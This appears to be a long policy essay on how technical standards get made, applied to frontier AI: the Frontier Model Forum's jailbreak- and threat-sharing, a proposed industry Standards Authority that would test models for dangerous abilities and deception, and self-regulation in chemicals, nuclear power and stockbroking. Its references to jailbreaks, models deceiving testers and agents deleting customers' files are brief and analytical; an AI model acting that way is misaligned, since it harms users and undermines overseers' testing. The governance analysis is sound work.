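Simcoe collected 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. Those that became standards took 774 days on average. Harder technical problems or overworked reviewers could also have slowed standards down, so Simcoe compared them with documents that the IETF publishes but doesn't endorse as standards, such as experimental proposals and advice on implementation. These documents took 595 days. The same working groups write them and they go through the same review, but companies have little reason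 to fight over them.

Simcoe calculated the percentage of commercial email domains on each working group's mailing list and called this the "suit-to-beard" ratio. Each extra percentage point added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with the unendorsed documents. The commercial share grew by about 30 percentage points during the 1990s, which implies a delay of roughly eight months.

The estimated effect depends on the method. Comparing only documents from the same working group reduces it to 5.4 days per point, while correcting for drafts that switched tracks raises it to 12.3, though that estimate is less precise. Every estimate implies a delay of several months. The delay was longest in the parts of the internet where companies were inventing new products, and close to zero in some other parts.

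Some of the delay may have been worthwhile, because designs can improve while a committee argues. In Simcoe's theory, the argument goes on too long only when the winners stand to gain privately and have no easy way to compensate the losers. Consistent with this theory, standards with academic or non-profit authors took about five months longer, again compared with unendorsed documents. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to offer in a compromise, since they couldn't trade patent licences or promise support on another standard.

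AI developers would start with the problem the IETF acquired later, because a common test for dangerous capabilities could affect when each of them may release a product, and each already has its own tests. A standard remedy for delay is to start before companies have committed to a design. It is mostly too late to do that for tests of today's models, but there may still be time for newer problems, such as how to test large teams of agents.

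### Deals made outside the room

Companies can start bargaining before the official meeting. *Clubs and Standards* (Leiponen, 2005) and a later article by the same economist examined the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which wrote specifications for mobile phone networks. 3GPP had over 300 member companies, and a proposal for a new feature needed at least four supporters. *Clubs and Standards* found that only 58 companies belonged to any of the supporting coalitions in 2000, with Ericsson, Motorola, Siemens and Nokia appearing most often. Most of the other members probably came to learn what the leaders were planning.

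The leaders also met in other industry associations and standards bodies. Motorola belonged to about 35 in 2002, although taking part in one could cost millions of dollars a year. Among 122 companies in 3GPP, each additional membership was associated with about 25% more chairmanships of 3GPP's technical groups, after adjusting for size, patents and private alliances. This could mean that outside contacts brought influence, or that influential companies joined more organizations.

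Leiponen's *Competing Through Cooperation* (2008) got closer to an answer by using two events that changed companies' contacts: a merger of consortia and the arrival of Asian firms. It found that taking part in consortia led companies to contribute more to new specifications, and that the contacts they made there helped them change existing ones.

These side meetings can speed up the official process, because proposals arrive with the main disputes settled. But a small company that sees a proposal for the first time at that stage will struggle to change it. If the largest AI developers agreed on a test among themselves and then took it to a standards body, the body would probably approve it sooner, but smaller developers and independent researchers would have less chance to point out that the test missed a danger or suited the companies that wrote it.

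### Choosing a friendly certifier

Companies can also choose which organisation to approach. Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole analysed that choice in *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations*. In their model, the owner of a technology picks a certifier, the certifier decides whether to endorse the technology, and users decide whether to adopt it. Some certifiers care more about the owner's interests and others more about quality. The owner wants the certifier most favourable to its interests whose endorsement users will still believe.

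Suppose customers will buy an AI model only if they are at least 80% sure it is safe. A friendly certifier passes every safe model and half the unsafe ones, while a strict one passes every safe model and a tenth of the unsafe ones. If customers start out 50% sure that a developer's model is safe, the friendly certificate raises their confidence to 67% and the strict one raises it to 91%, so the developer needs the strict one. If they start out 70% sure, the friendly certificate is enough, because it raises their confidence to 82%.

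This leads to the surprising prediction that friendlier certifiers should attract better technologies. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested the theory on the policies of real standards bodies. They found that bodies oriented towards technology owners demanded fewer concessions from them, such as giving up royalties, and that friendlier bodies handled better standards. But Leiponen points out that they used a technology's maturity to represent its quality, and that their theory assumes each company chooses a single body, when large companies usually join many.

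The theory also assumes that customers know how strict each certifier is, but in AI they often won't. A company selling AI agents can already choose between AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001, and few of its customers could explain how the two differ. If customers treat all certificates alike, even a developer with a dangerous model can go to the most lenient certifier.

### AI standards against the clock

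In May 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards supporting the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. The request covered ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. The standards bodies missed the deadline of 30 April 2025, partly because legislators didn't finish the Act until 2024. Their experts therefore spent the first year writing standards for a law that was still changing.

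In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC set a new target of late 2026 and agreed to some shortcuts. Small groups would finish the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its first ballot could skip the usual second one. Skipping the second ballot saves time by removing a point at which members can object. The Commission can also break a deadlock, because the Act lets it write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies don't deliver.

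Documents that didn't need a consensus among national standards bodies came out much closer to their deadlines. The American documents below are from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency.

| Document | Due | Published | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| **NIST's AI Risk Management Framework** | 1 January 2023 | 26 January 2023 | NIST, after consultation |
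| **NIST's guidance on generative AI** | 26 July 2024 | 26 July 2024 | NIST, after consultation |
| **EU code of practice for general-purpose AI** | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | Experts appointed by the Commission |
| **European standards for the AI Act** | 30 April 2025 | Deadline missed, new target late 2026 | CEN and CENELEC members |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because NIST's documents are voluntary and contain no pass mark, so companies had little reason to obstruct them. In that respect they resemble the IETF's unendorsed documents, which also came out sooner.

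The main international result so far is ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. Because it contains so little about any particular model, it can remain applicable through several generations of models, but developers can't use it to determine which capabilities are too dangerous to release.

Standards for the models themselves would have to keep up with releases that come months apart. If a committee had started work when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and taken the IETF's average of 774 days, it would have finished in late April 2025. By then OpenAI had released GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.1 and o3. A test designed for GPT-4 might not have accounted for the way o1 and o3 reason at length before answering.

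A standards body could cope with this by standardising only what changes slowly. For example, it could specify how testers should get access to a model, how hard they must try to bring out its abilities and what they must record. A smaller technical group could then replace the test questions every few months without another ballot. Farrell and Simcoe describe something similar in other industries, where a committee that can't agree on everything publishes a partial "framework" and leaves the rest open. But a framework leaves out whatever is hardest to agree on, which in AI probably includes the level of danger at which a developer has to stop.

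### Why plugs enforce themselves

Once most sockets in a country have the same shape, a company that sells a different plug only hurts itself. Simcoe calls compatibility standards "self-enforcing" for this reason. Self-enforcement also makes them convenient to study, because any delay comes from reaching agreement rather than from worry about cheating.

AI has standards of this kind too. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside data and tools. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced support for it by April 2025. The protocol needed no committee to negotiate it or regulator to enforce it, because a model that can use more tools is a better product.

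A costly safety standard works differently. Suppose six developers agree to a test that costs each of them 10 in delayed sales, and each developer's compliance is worth 3 to every one of the six because it makes an industry-wide disaster less likely. If all six comply, each gets 18 − 10, or 8. A developer that secretly skips the test still gets 15 from the other five and pays nothing. If all six skip it for this reason, each gets 0. Publishing the standard doesn't change these numbers, although it makes cheating easier to define.

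Many AI standards will contain both kinds of rule. Developers that exchange incident reports gain from using the same format and have no reason to depart from it, but they may still have good reasons not to file a report. A developer might also adopt a standard's method for measuring a model's hacking ability but ignore its rules for responding to a high score.

Buyers, insurers and governments can make compliance worthwhile by refusing to deal with companies that don't meet the standard. In the example, a penalty of more than 7 for skipping the test would be enough, provided somebody could detect that a company had skipped it. But companies fight harder over rules that will cost them money. A voluntary safety standard may therefore get through a committee quickly, while one that decides who can sell a model in Europe gives every developer a reason to hold out for the version that suits it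 best.

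## What do the AI developers' own consortia do?

AI developers can also write rules in their own consortia, without going through a standards body. Six of them already run one, the Frontier Model Forum, which passes warnings between its members and publishes advice. Three of those six, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, are planning another, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would act much more like a regulator, setting rules for testing models, reporting accidents and approving auditors.

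### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It had the same six members in June 2026, when its executive director described its work to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026).

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, and must publicly acknowledge that these models carry risks, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it beats every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model released in December 2026 therefore has to beat what was widely available in December 2025, which a company several months behind the leaders could manage. The Forum chose this generous definition to bring in more companies, but its membership hasn't grown since 2024.

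According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees it. The founders had promised an advisory board of people from varied backgrounds. The Forum still promised one in a 2024 version of *Our mission*, but the 2026 version doesn't mention it. Outsiders therefore seem to have no formal say in what the Forum does.

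The Frontier Model Forum has allocated more than $10 million to research and testing, a small sum for companies the size of its members. It has published reports on developers' safety frameworks, advice on securing AI agents, and a scale for rating jailbreaks that could help hackers. Getting a model to explain a well-known software flaw and getting it to write a working attack on a power grid both count as jailbreaks, and a common scale helps companies decide which to fix first. Members are free to ignore all of this guidance.

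The Forum has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole promised the subcommittee not to advocate specific policies. But he urged policymakers to build on existing channels for sharing information rather than create new ones, and the Forum runs one of those channels.

### How the sharing agreement works

In 2023, the founders gave the Forum the job of setting up information sharing, but members didn't sign an agreement until March 2025. For about a year before that, the Forum worked with the members' experts and lawyers on what companies could share and what legal protection they would need. It also tried a simpler method. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum alerted researchers at the other companies.

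The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members can share. The last column below applies von Hippel's finding that rivals trade knowledge when they gain little by keeping it to themselves.

| What members can share | Examples | What a company gains by keeping it secret |
|---|---|---|
| **Vulnerabilities and other flaws** | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data | Little, unless the flaw embarrasses a rival |
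| **Threats** | Hacker groups, their methods, signs of an attack | Little |
| **Capabilities of concern** | A model's ability to help make biological weapons, attack computers or act by itself | Possibly a lot, because it shows how good an unreleased model is |

Suppose Anthropic discovers a jailbreak that might work on Gemini, Google's model. It can pass the details to the other members of the Frontier Model Forum through the Forum's confidential channel. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which Google can then use the details, including testing its models, training them to resist the attack and improving its monitoring. All nine concern safety or security, so Google couldn't use the jailbreak in a sales pitch about Claude's weaknesses.

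These limits are a sensible way to stop members exploiting what they learn. They should work well for jailbreaks, since members have little use for one beyond what the limits allow. They are weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a company that hears that a rival's model can hack into networks unaided also learns that such a model is possible, and it can't forget this when it plans its next product.

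Sharing is voluntary, and at first only members could take part. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing with other companies, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this and considering what it might share with governments. Members also have their own voluntary channels to the US government.

The Frontier Model Forum has described only in general terms what its members shared. Its *Progress Update* mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum used some of this material to write guidance and build test data for "dual-use" requests, which could come from a legitimate researcher or an attacker. In May it reported that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

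That may well be true, but outsiders can't check it. The Forum hasn't published the text of the agreement, how many warnings members have sent or which flaws they fixed as a result. It also hasn't disclosed whether all six contribute or some only receive warnings, or what happens to a member that misuses one. The Forum could answer much of this without helping attackers, for example by publishing how many warnings each member sent and how long the others typically took to act on them.

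It also wants to keep sharing separate from incident reporting, which it defines as formal notice, usually required by law, to a government authority after a specific event. It argues that near misses should mostly be shared voluntarily, because companies would tell their rivals less if doing so also created a duty to tell the government. The worry is reasonable, but under voluntary sharing a government hears about near misses only if companies choose to tell it, and near misses are often the best warning of a serious accident.

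### Did sharing on copied models serve safety or commerce?

By April 2026 members were also sharing information about Chinese developers copying their models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation has many legitimate uses. The dispute is over doing it on an industrial scale, against the terms of service of the company that owns the stronger model. A copier might spread its questions across many accounts and several companies, so developers that share information have a better chance of detecting it.

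Meserole argued against such copying on security grounds. The student model gains the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Foreign rivals can then build better models faster, and hackers linked to their governments can use those models against the United States. If a developer releases the copy openly, anyone can run it without a company watching for misuse.

This is a real danger, but the last part of the argument applies just as well to a powerful open model that a Forum member trained without copying.

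The commercial motive is at least as strong. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which nearly matched the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reported widespread speculation that Moonshot had distilled it from their models. A competitor that gets most of the abilities without most of the research costs can undercut the companies that paid for the research.

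Sharing therefore served both safety and the developers' commercial interests, and the commercial interests alone would have been reason enough to share. So it is weak evidence that the Forum can persuade developers to give anything up for safety. It is better evidence that rivals cooperate readily when they face a common competitor. Such cooperation also worries competition authorities. Meserole asked the government for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

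### From a federal watchdog to a private one

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a much stronger organisation. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, took as a model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under federal supervision. The AI version would work like this:

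1. The body sets benchmarks, and any model that reaches them counts as frontier, whatever country it comes from and whether it is open or closed.
2. Developers voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests them for dangerous abilities, such as hacking and helping to make biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Government agencies and laboratories help where national security is involved.
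4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.
5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers.

The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter. It would design them with the developers at first, but later write secret ones so that nobody could train a model to pass them. A promise to hand over a model "up to 30 days" before release is weak, because a developer could meet it by handing the model over the day before.

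Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis called for a U.S.-led global AI watchdog. He envisioned a board with an independent majority and hoped the watchdog would be running by the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted something stricter, a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

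Microsoft's chief executive supported the Hassabis proposal, as did David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who generally opposes technology regulation. The White House considered a version under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA. Kahn notes that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal power to delegate authority to a self-regulating body.

A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李's fuller account, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got further involved.

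The three companies had been meeting as a working group since July. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. There was no public sign of a launch by early December.

According to 李, the Authority's four main jobs would be to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing promises, and certify independent auditors. The working group hadn't decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members of the group thought it lacked the resources to keep up.

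Candidates for its leading posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, was a possible scientific adviser. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on their list.

### What disappeared with the government

The September plan keeps much of the work Hassabis proposed but has no federal oversight, so it lacks the step that would have made testing compulsory.

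| | Frontier Model Forum | Hassabis's July proposal | September plan for the Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Membership** | Six developers | Any developer with a frontier model | Three founders, the rest undecided |
| **Monitoring** | No public checks on members | The body tests models, with government help | Outside testers and certified auditors, with its own testing undecided |
| **Sanctions** | None made public | Eventually, no US deployment without a pass | Not announced |
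| **Independence from funders** | Members pay the fees and supply the board | Mostly industry money, but an independent majority on the board | Not announced |

Three of the Forum's six members may have wanted a separate organisation because the six disagree about regulation. Zuckerberg, whose company Meta is a Forum member, opposed the federal version. As Provan and Kenis would expect, three companies that want common rules should find it easier to write them than six that don't all want them. But fewer companies support the rules at the start, and Meta and many developers of open models weren't expected to be in the first round of assessments.

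The Authority would still add to the Forum's work. For example, it could certify auditors, which could stop a developer from hiring a friend with no relevant expertise and calling the result an independent audit. Transaction cost theory also supports giving this task to an independent third party, and the Forum is not an obvious candidate because it is run by the companies under audit.

Incident reporting is less promising. Common rules would make reports easier to compare, and a developer that broke them would find it harder to plead ignorance. But the founders haven't said whether anyone would have the right to inspect a developer's records for accidents it hid. It is also unclear whether the reports would go to the government.

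The biggest loss may be the ability to coordinate a slowdown. Hassabis wanted the body to be able to do this, but 李 doesn't list it among the Authority's jobs. A private group of competitors would also face much greater legal risk if it tried.

### Why the founders don't want to wait

Speed is a good argument for a private body. The European standards for the AI Act were more than a year late, while Hassabis wanted new tests roughly every quarter. A small group of companies can hire a director and start work as soon as it agrees on the budget.

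Companies also have most of the people who know how to test frontier models, and the computing power to do it. Hassabis argued that the body would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract such people. A government office can struggle to compete for them. CAISI's director resigned in July after about three months. The administration had already replaced its first choice for the post because that person had worked for Anthropic.

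The existing alternative was also chaotic. In June the government used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. Developers have a good commercial reason to prefer predictable tests, even demanding ones, but they will favor rules that make releases predictable over rules that might block a release.

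### Raising the drawbridge

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Gomez objected to who writes the guardrails for AI and whose interests they protect, but didn't dispute that AI needs them.

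Compliance costs are one way to keep competitors out. If testing, paperwork and audits cost $20 million for each frontier model, that is 0.2% of annual sales for a developer that sells $10 billion a year, but 10% for a newcomer that sells $200 million. 财联社's *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports that analysts worry such costs would add to the expense of computing power, which already keeps small companies out.

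Hassabis tried to deal with this by exempting models below the frontier. That protects most startups, but a newcomer would face the costs just as it becomes good enough to threaten the leaders, who would also have helped to choose the benchmarks that define the frontier. Charging fees in proportion to sales would be a better remedy than letting newcomers skip the tests, because a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's.

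### Does a voluntary body delay the law?

Some critics fear that politicians will treat a private body as a reason to do nothing. 李 quotes a person involved in the Forum's work who thought companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations to answer public worry without solving the problem. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary rules but wanted a precise plan for making them mandatory, along with independent audits.

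The strength of this objection depends on how likely a law was without the voluntary body. Suppose a good law would be worth 10 to the public and a voluntary body 3. If the chance of a law without the body is 50%, waiting for it is worth 5. If the body cuts that chance to 20%, the public can expect 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 3, or 4.4, so the body does more harm than good. If the body cuts the chance only to 40%, the public can expect 5.8 and is better off. And if the chance of a law was only 20% without the body, waiting is worth 2, so the body, worth 3, is an improvement even if it eliminates any chance of a law.

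In September 2026, with the White House draft shelved, the founders could argue that they were in this last position. The argument gets weaker as a law becomes more likely. Some Forum members are asking for a law. Amodei had called for a federal agency with blocking powers, and Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. These requests are evidence against the idea that the companies use consortia only to prevent legislation, although a company risks little by asking for a law that may not pass.

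### Who could make a developer comply?

In the earlier example of six developers and a costly test, each did better by secretly skipping the test unless the penalty was more than 7. The Authority's founders haven't said what its penalty would be. It could refuse a certificate, publish a failed test or expel a member, but these would hurt a developer only if customers, insurers or governments care about them. A developer that expects to win the race could also leave the Authority.

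FINRA has less of this problem because federal law backs it. Copying FINRA's structure without that backing gives the Authority the same potential conflicts of interest but not the same powers.

Those conflicts could begin with money. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, two of whom held senior AI posts in the US government, compare the idea to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The three also argue that an independent majority on the board isn't enough, because members who represent the public can develop conflicts of interest too.

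Under the plan, experts paid entirely with non-industry money would define "safe" and "tested", developers would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the tests. This would keep companies from funding the people who set the standards they must meet, but someone else would have to fund those experts, and the plan doesn't identify a donor.

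Nguyen and colleagues' proposal on access would be easier for the Authority to adopt. They would have developers commit money and access together for several years, rather than decide on access one release at a time. The commitment would include access to models that developers use internally but haven't released. A developer that disliked a result could then no longer quietly cut off the evaluator's budget or its access to the next model. The founders could write this into the Authority's membership contracts before it opens, without waiting for Congress.

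## Has self-regulation made other hazardous industries safer?

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be a form of self-regulation, in which an industry writes and polices its own rules. American chemical makers, nuclear power companies and stockbrokers have all tried this, and their organisations differ a lot in their power to punish members that break the rules.

| | Responsible Care (chemicals) | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | FINRA (stockbrokers) |
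|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has to join** | Members of the main trade association | Nobody by law, but the industry's insurer expects it | Nearly every firm that sells securities to the public |
| **Who checks** | The companies themselves, with compulsory outside audits from 2005 | Teams of permanent staff and people from other plants | FINRA's own examiners |
| **Who sees the results** | The trade association | The chief executives of all the nuclear companies | The public can look up disciplinary records |
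| **Harshest penalty** | Expulsion, which had never happened by 2000 | Loss of insurance, or a warning to the federal regulator | Expulsion, which puts a broker out of business |

### Who joined Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The leak hurt the reputation of every chemical company, because most Americans didn't distinguish between them. Between 1980 and 1990 the share who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched Responsible Care in the United States in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it.

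The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices but no targets. The pollution code, for example, included "ongoing reduction" of waste but set no amount. A company could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described its treatment of laggards as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

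*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this worked, using data on 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. American plants have to report their toxic chemical emissions to the government. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict.

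Large companies, well-known companies and companies that mostly made chemicals were the most likely to join. They had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Suppose an accident at any company costs the industry 1,000 in lost sales, shared in proportion to company size, and a programme cuts the yearly chance of an accident by two percentage points. The programme then saves the industry an average of 20 a year. A company with 30% of sales gains 6 of that, so it would pay for the programme alone even if it cost 5 a year. A company with 1% gains 0.2 and would rather let others pay.

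Companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business were also more likely to join. Some may have wanted help, while others may have wanted to be able to cite the programme as evidence that they had been careful if they caused an accident.

Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was small, about a ninth of the typical variation in companies' yearly improvement. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. None of their tests showed that membership sped up improvement.

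Toxic emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the same period, but after 1990 the members' yearly rate of improvement rose by only about 2 percentage points, compared with about 11 for non-members. An association that looked only at its own members would have missed this difference and could have declared the programme a success.

### Fewer accidents, but no less pollution

A simple comparison of members and non-members can be unfair to Responsible Care if the companies that joined would have struggled anyway. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with this by looking for influences on a company's decision to join that shouldn't directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a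 Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow to join, but it wouldn't directly change emissions from a Dow plant in Louisiana. If the Louisiana plant's emissions then change, the programme is a plausible reason.

A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 estimated that membership in a self-regulation programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of reductions. An earlier version of the study, with fewer plants, found no clear average effect in its main tests. The size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version found that the programme reduced pollution.

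The same two economists found a very different result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, put the figure at only 0.66. The first method also showed a larger fall for accidents involving process safety or breaches of the codes than for accidents of all kinds, which is odd. The exact numbers are therefore hard to rely on, though both methods showed a reduction.

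If a programme prevents accidents but not pollution, the reason is probably that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from a slow release of toxic chemicals. Shared advice is enough when companies already want the result. Similarly, an AI developer has its own reasons to stop an agent from deleting a customer's files, but fewer reasons to spend money preventing harm that would mostly fall on strangers.

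To remedy this, the association has required independent audits since 2005. Auditors visit each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants, and companies renew their certificates every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no statistically significant effect on accidents across 1,136 plants.

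These results don't prove that auditing is useless, because the certificate doesn't require emissions to fall by any particular amount. It shows that a company has a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, so an honest auditor can pass a company whose pollution is getting worse. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, has the same weakness, and certifying auditors for frontier models won't help much if they only check paperwork.

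### Twenty inspectors and a closed room

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. That December, the nuclear companies created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees presented it as a surprising success for self-regulation. Nuclear companies had previously kept to themselves, but they now saw that another accident anywhere might put them all out of business. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives this as the reason they let INPO put pressure on them.

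*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, gives the fullest description of how INPO works. The commission was considering a similar body for oil companies. INPO then inspected 66 sites, run by 26 companies, every two years. Each team had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies just for that inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and another week or two writing and reviewing its report. It also watched the plant's staff handle simulated emergencies.

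INPO avoids checklists because they encourage people to tick boxes. Its inspectors write up each serious gap and its causes as an "area for improvement" and then work with the plant to close it, as the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes. INPO also circulates lessons from accidents and near misses to all the plants, and removes the site's name from lessons that come from inspections.

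INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and reads out every grade. About 40% of sites get a 1, and another 40% to 50% get a 2. An executive whose plant gets a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 means the plant has to shut down, and no plant had received one since the late 1980s. INPO congratulates only the companies with a 1 at the conference dinner, in front of all the other attendees.

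Executives took this seriously. Michael Morris, who chaired a company with dozens of power plants, said he always knew how its nuclear plant was doing but was less sure about some of its coal plants, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

The grades also affect what companies pay for insurance. The nuclear companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their own sites. It can read the grades at INPO's office but can't take copies, and it charges less for well-run plants. A company that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight elsewhere, which none had ever tried to do.

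INPO could afford good inspectors. It had about 400 staff and paid salaries that matched the industry's. Its budget for 2010 alone was $99 million, roughly ten times the total the Frontier Model Forum has allocated to research and testing.

INPO's reputation for toughness dates from its handling of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 its inspectors reported serious problems at the plant, including staff asleep on the job. They followed up with letters, meetings and more inspections, but the owner still didn't do enough. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), then ordered the plant to shut. When the owner submitted a plan for reopening, a panel convened by INPO condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

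Private pressure had failed for years until the NRC stepped in. INPO normally keeps its grades from the public, but it tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. King and Lenox quote Rees, who calls this arrangement a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

### How much credit does INPO deserve?

American nuclear plants have become much safer since the 1980s. The Deepwater Horizon commission reported that they had cut their rate of collective radiation accidents to a sixth of its earlier level and had far fewer automatic emergency shutdowns. Slides by INPO's former head James Ellis show that from 2007 to 2014 the typical reactor could produce about 91% of its maximum output. That figure mainly measures reliability and hardly changed over those years.

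INPO doesn't deserve all the credit for this. After Three Mile Island, the government also tightened its rules, and the companies had a frightening accident to learn from. From the late 1990s, nearly half the country's reactors also passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets, and a few large owners bought many of them. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram linked those changes in ownership to a 10% improvement in operating performance, mostly from fewer and shorter outages.

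Researchers could test the effect of Responsible Care because some chemical companies stayed out of it. Every nuclear company joined INPO, which probably made it strong but also makes its effect almost impossible to measure, because there are no non-members to compare with.

INPO has also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that corrosion had eaten into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only about three-eighths of an inch of material to hold back the coolant. INPO had existed for more than 20 years by then, and the NRC had let the plant keep running despite strong signs that it was breaking the rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial. By contrast, the blogger Jack Devanney complains that INPO treats any release of radiation as intolerable and ignores the cost of its caution.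 He would make inspectors compete for work and report to the insurers, which is close to the regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark proposed for AI.

Still, Peach Bottom is good evidence that INPO could help force a large company to change its management against its will, which Responsible Care never achieved. INPO has probably made nuclear power safer, though nobody can say by how much.

### FINRA can put a broker out of business

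FINRA, the model for Hassabis's proposed AI watchdog, has legal powers that neither INPO nor Responsible Care had. Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, so a broker can't escape the rules by resigning. FINRA examines its members and can fine, suspend or expel them, and it can ban individuals from the industry. Firms can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. The SEC has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules before they take effect.

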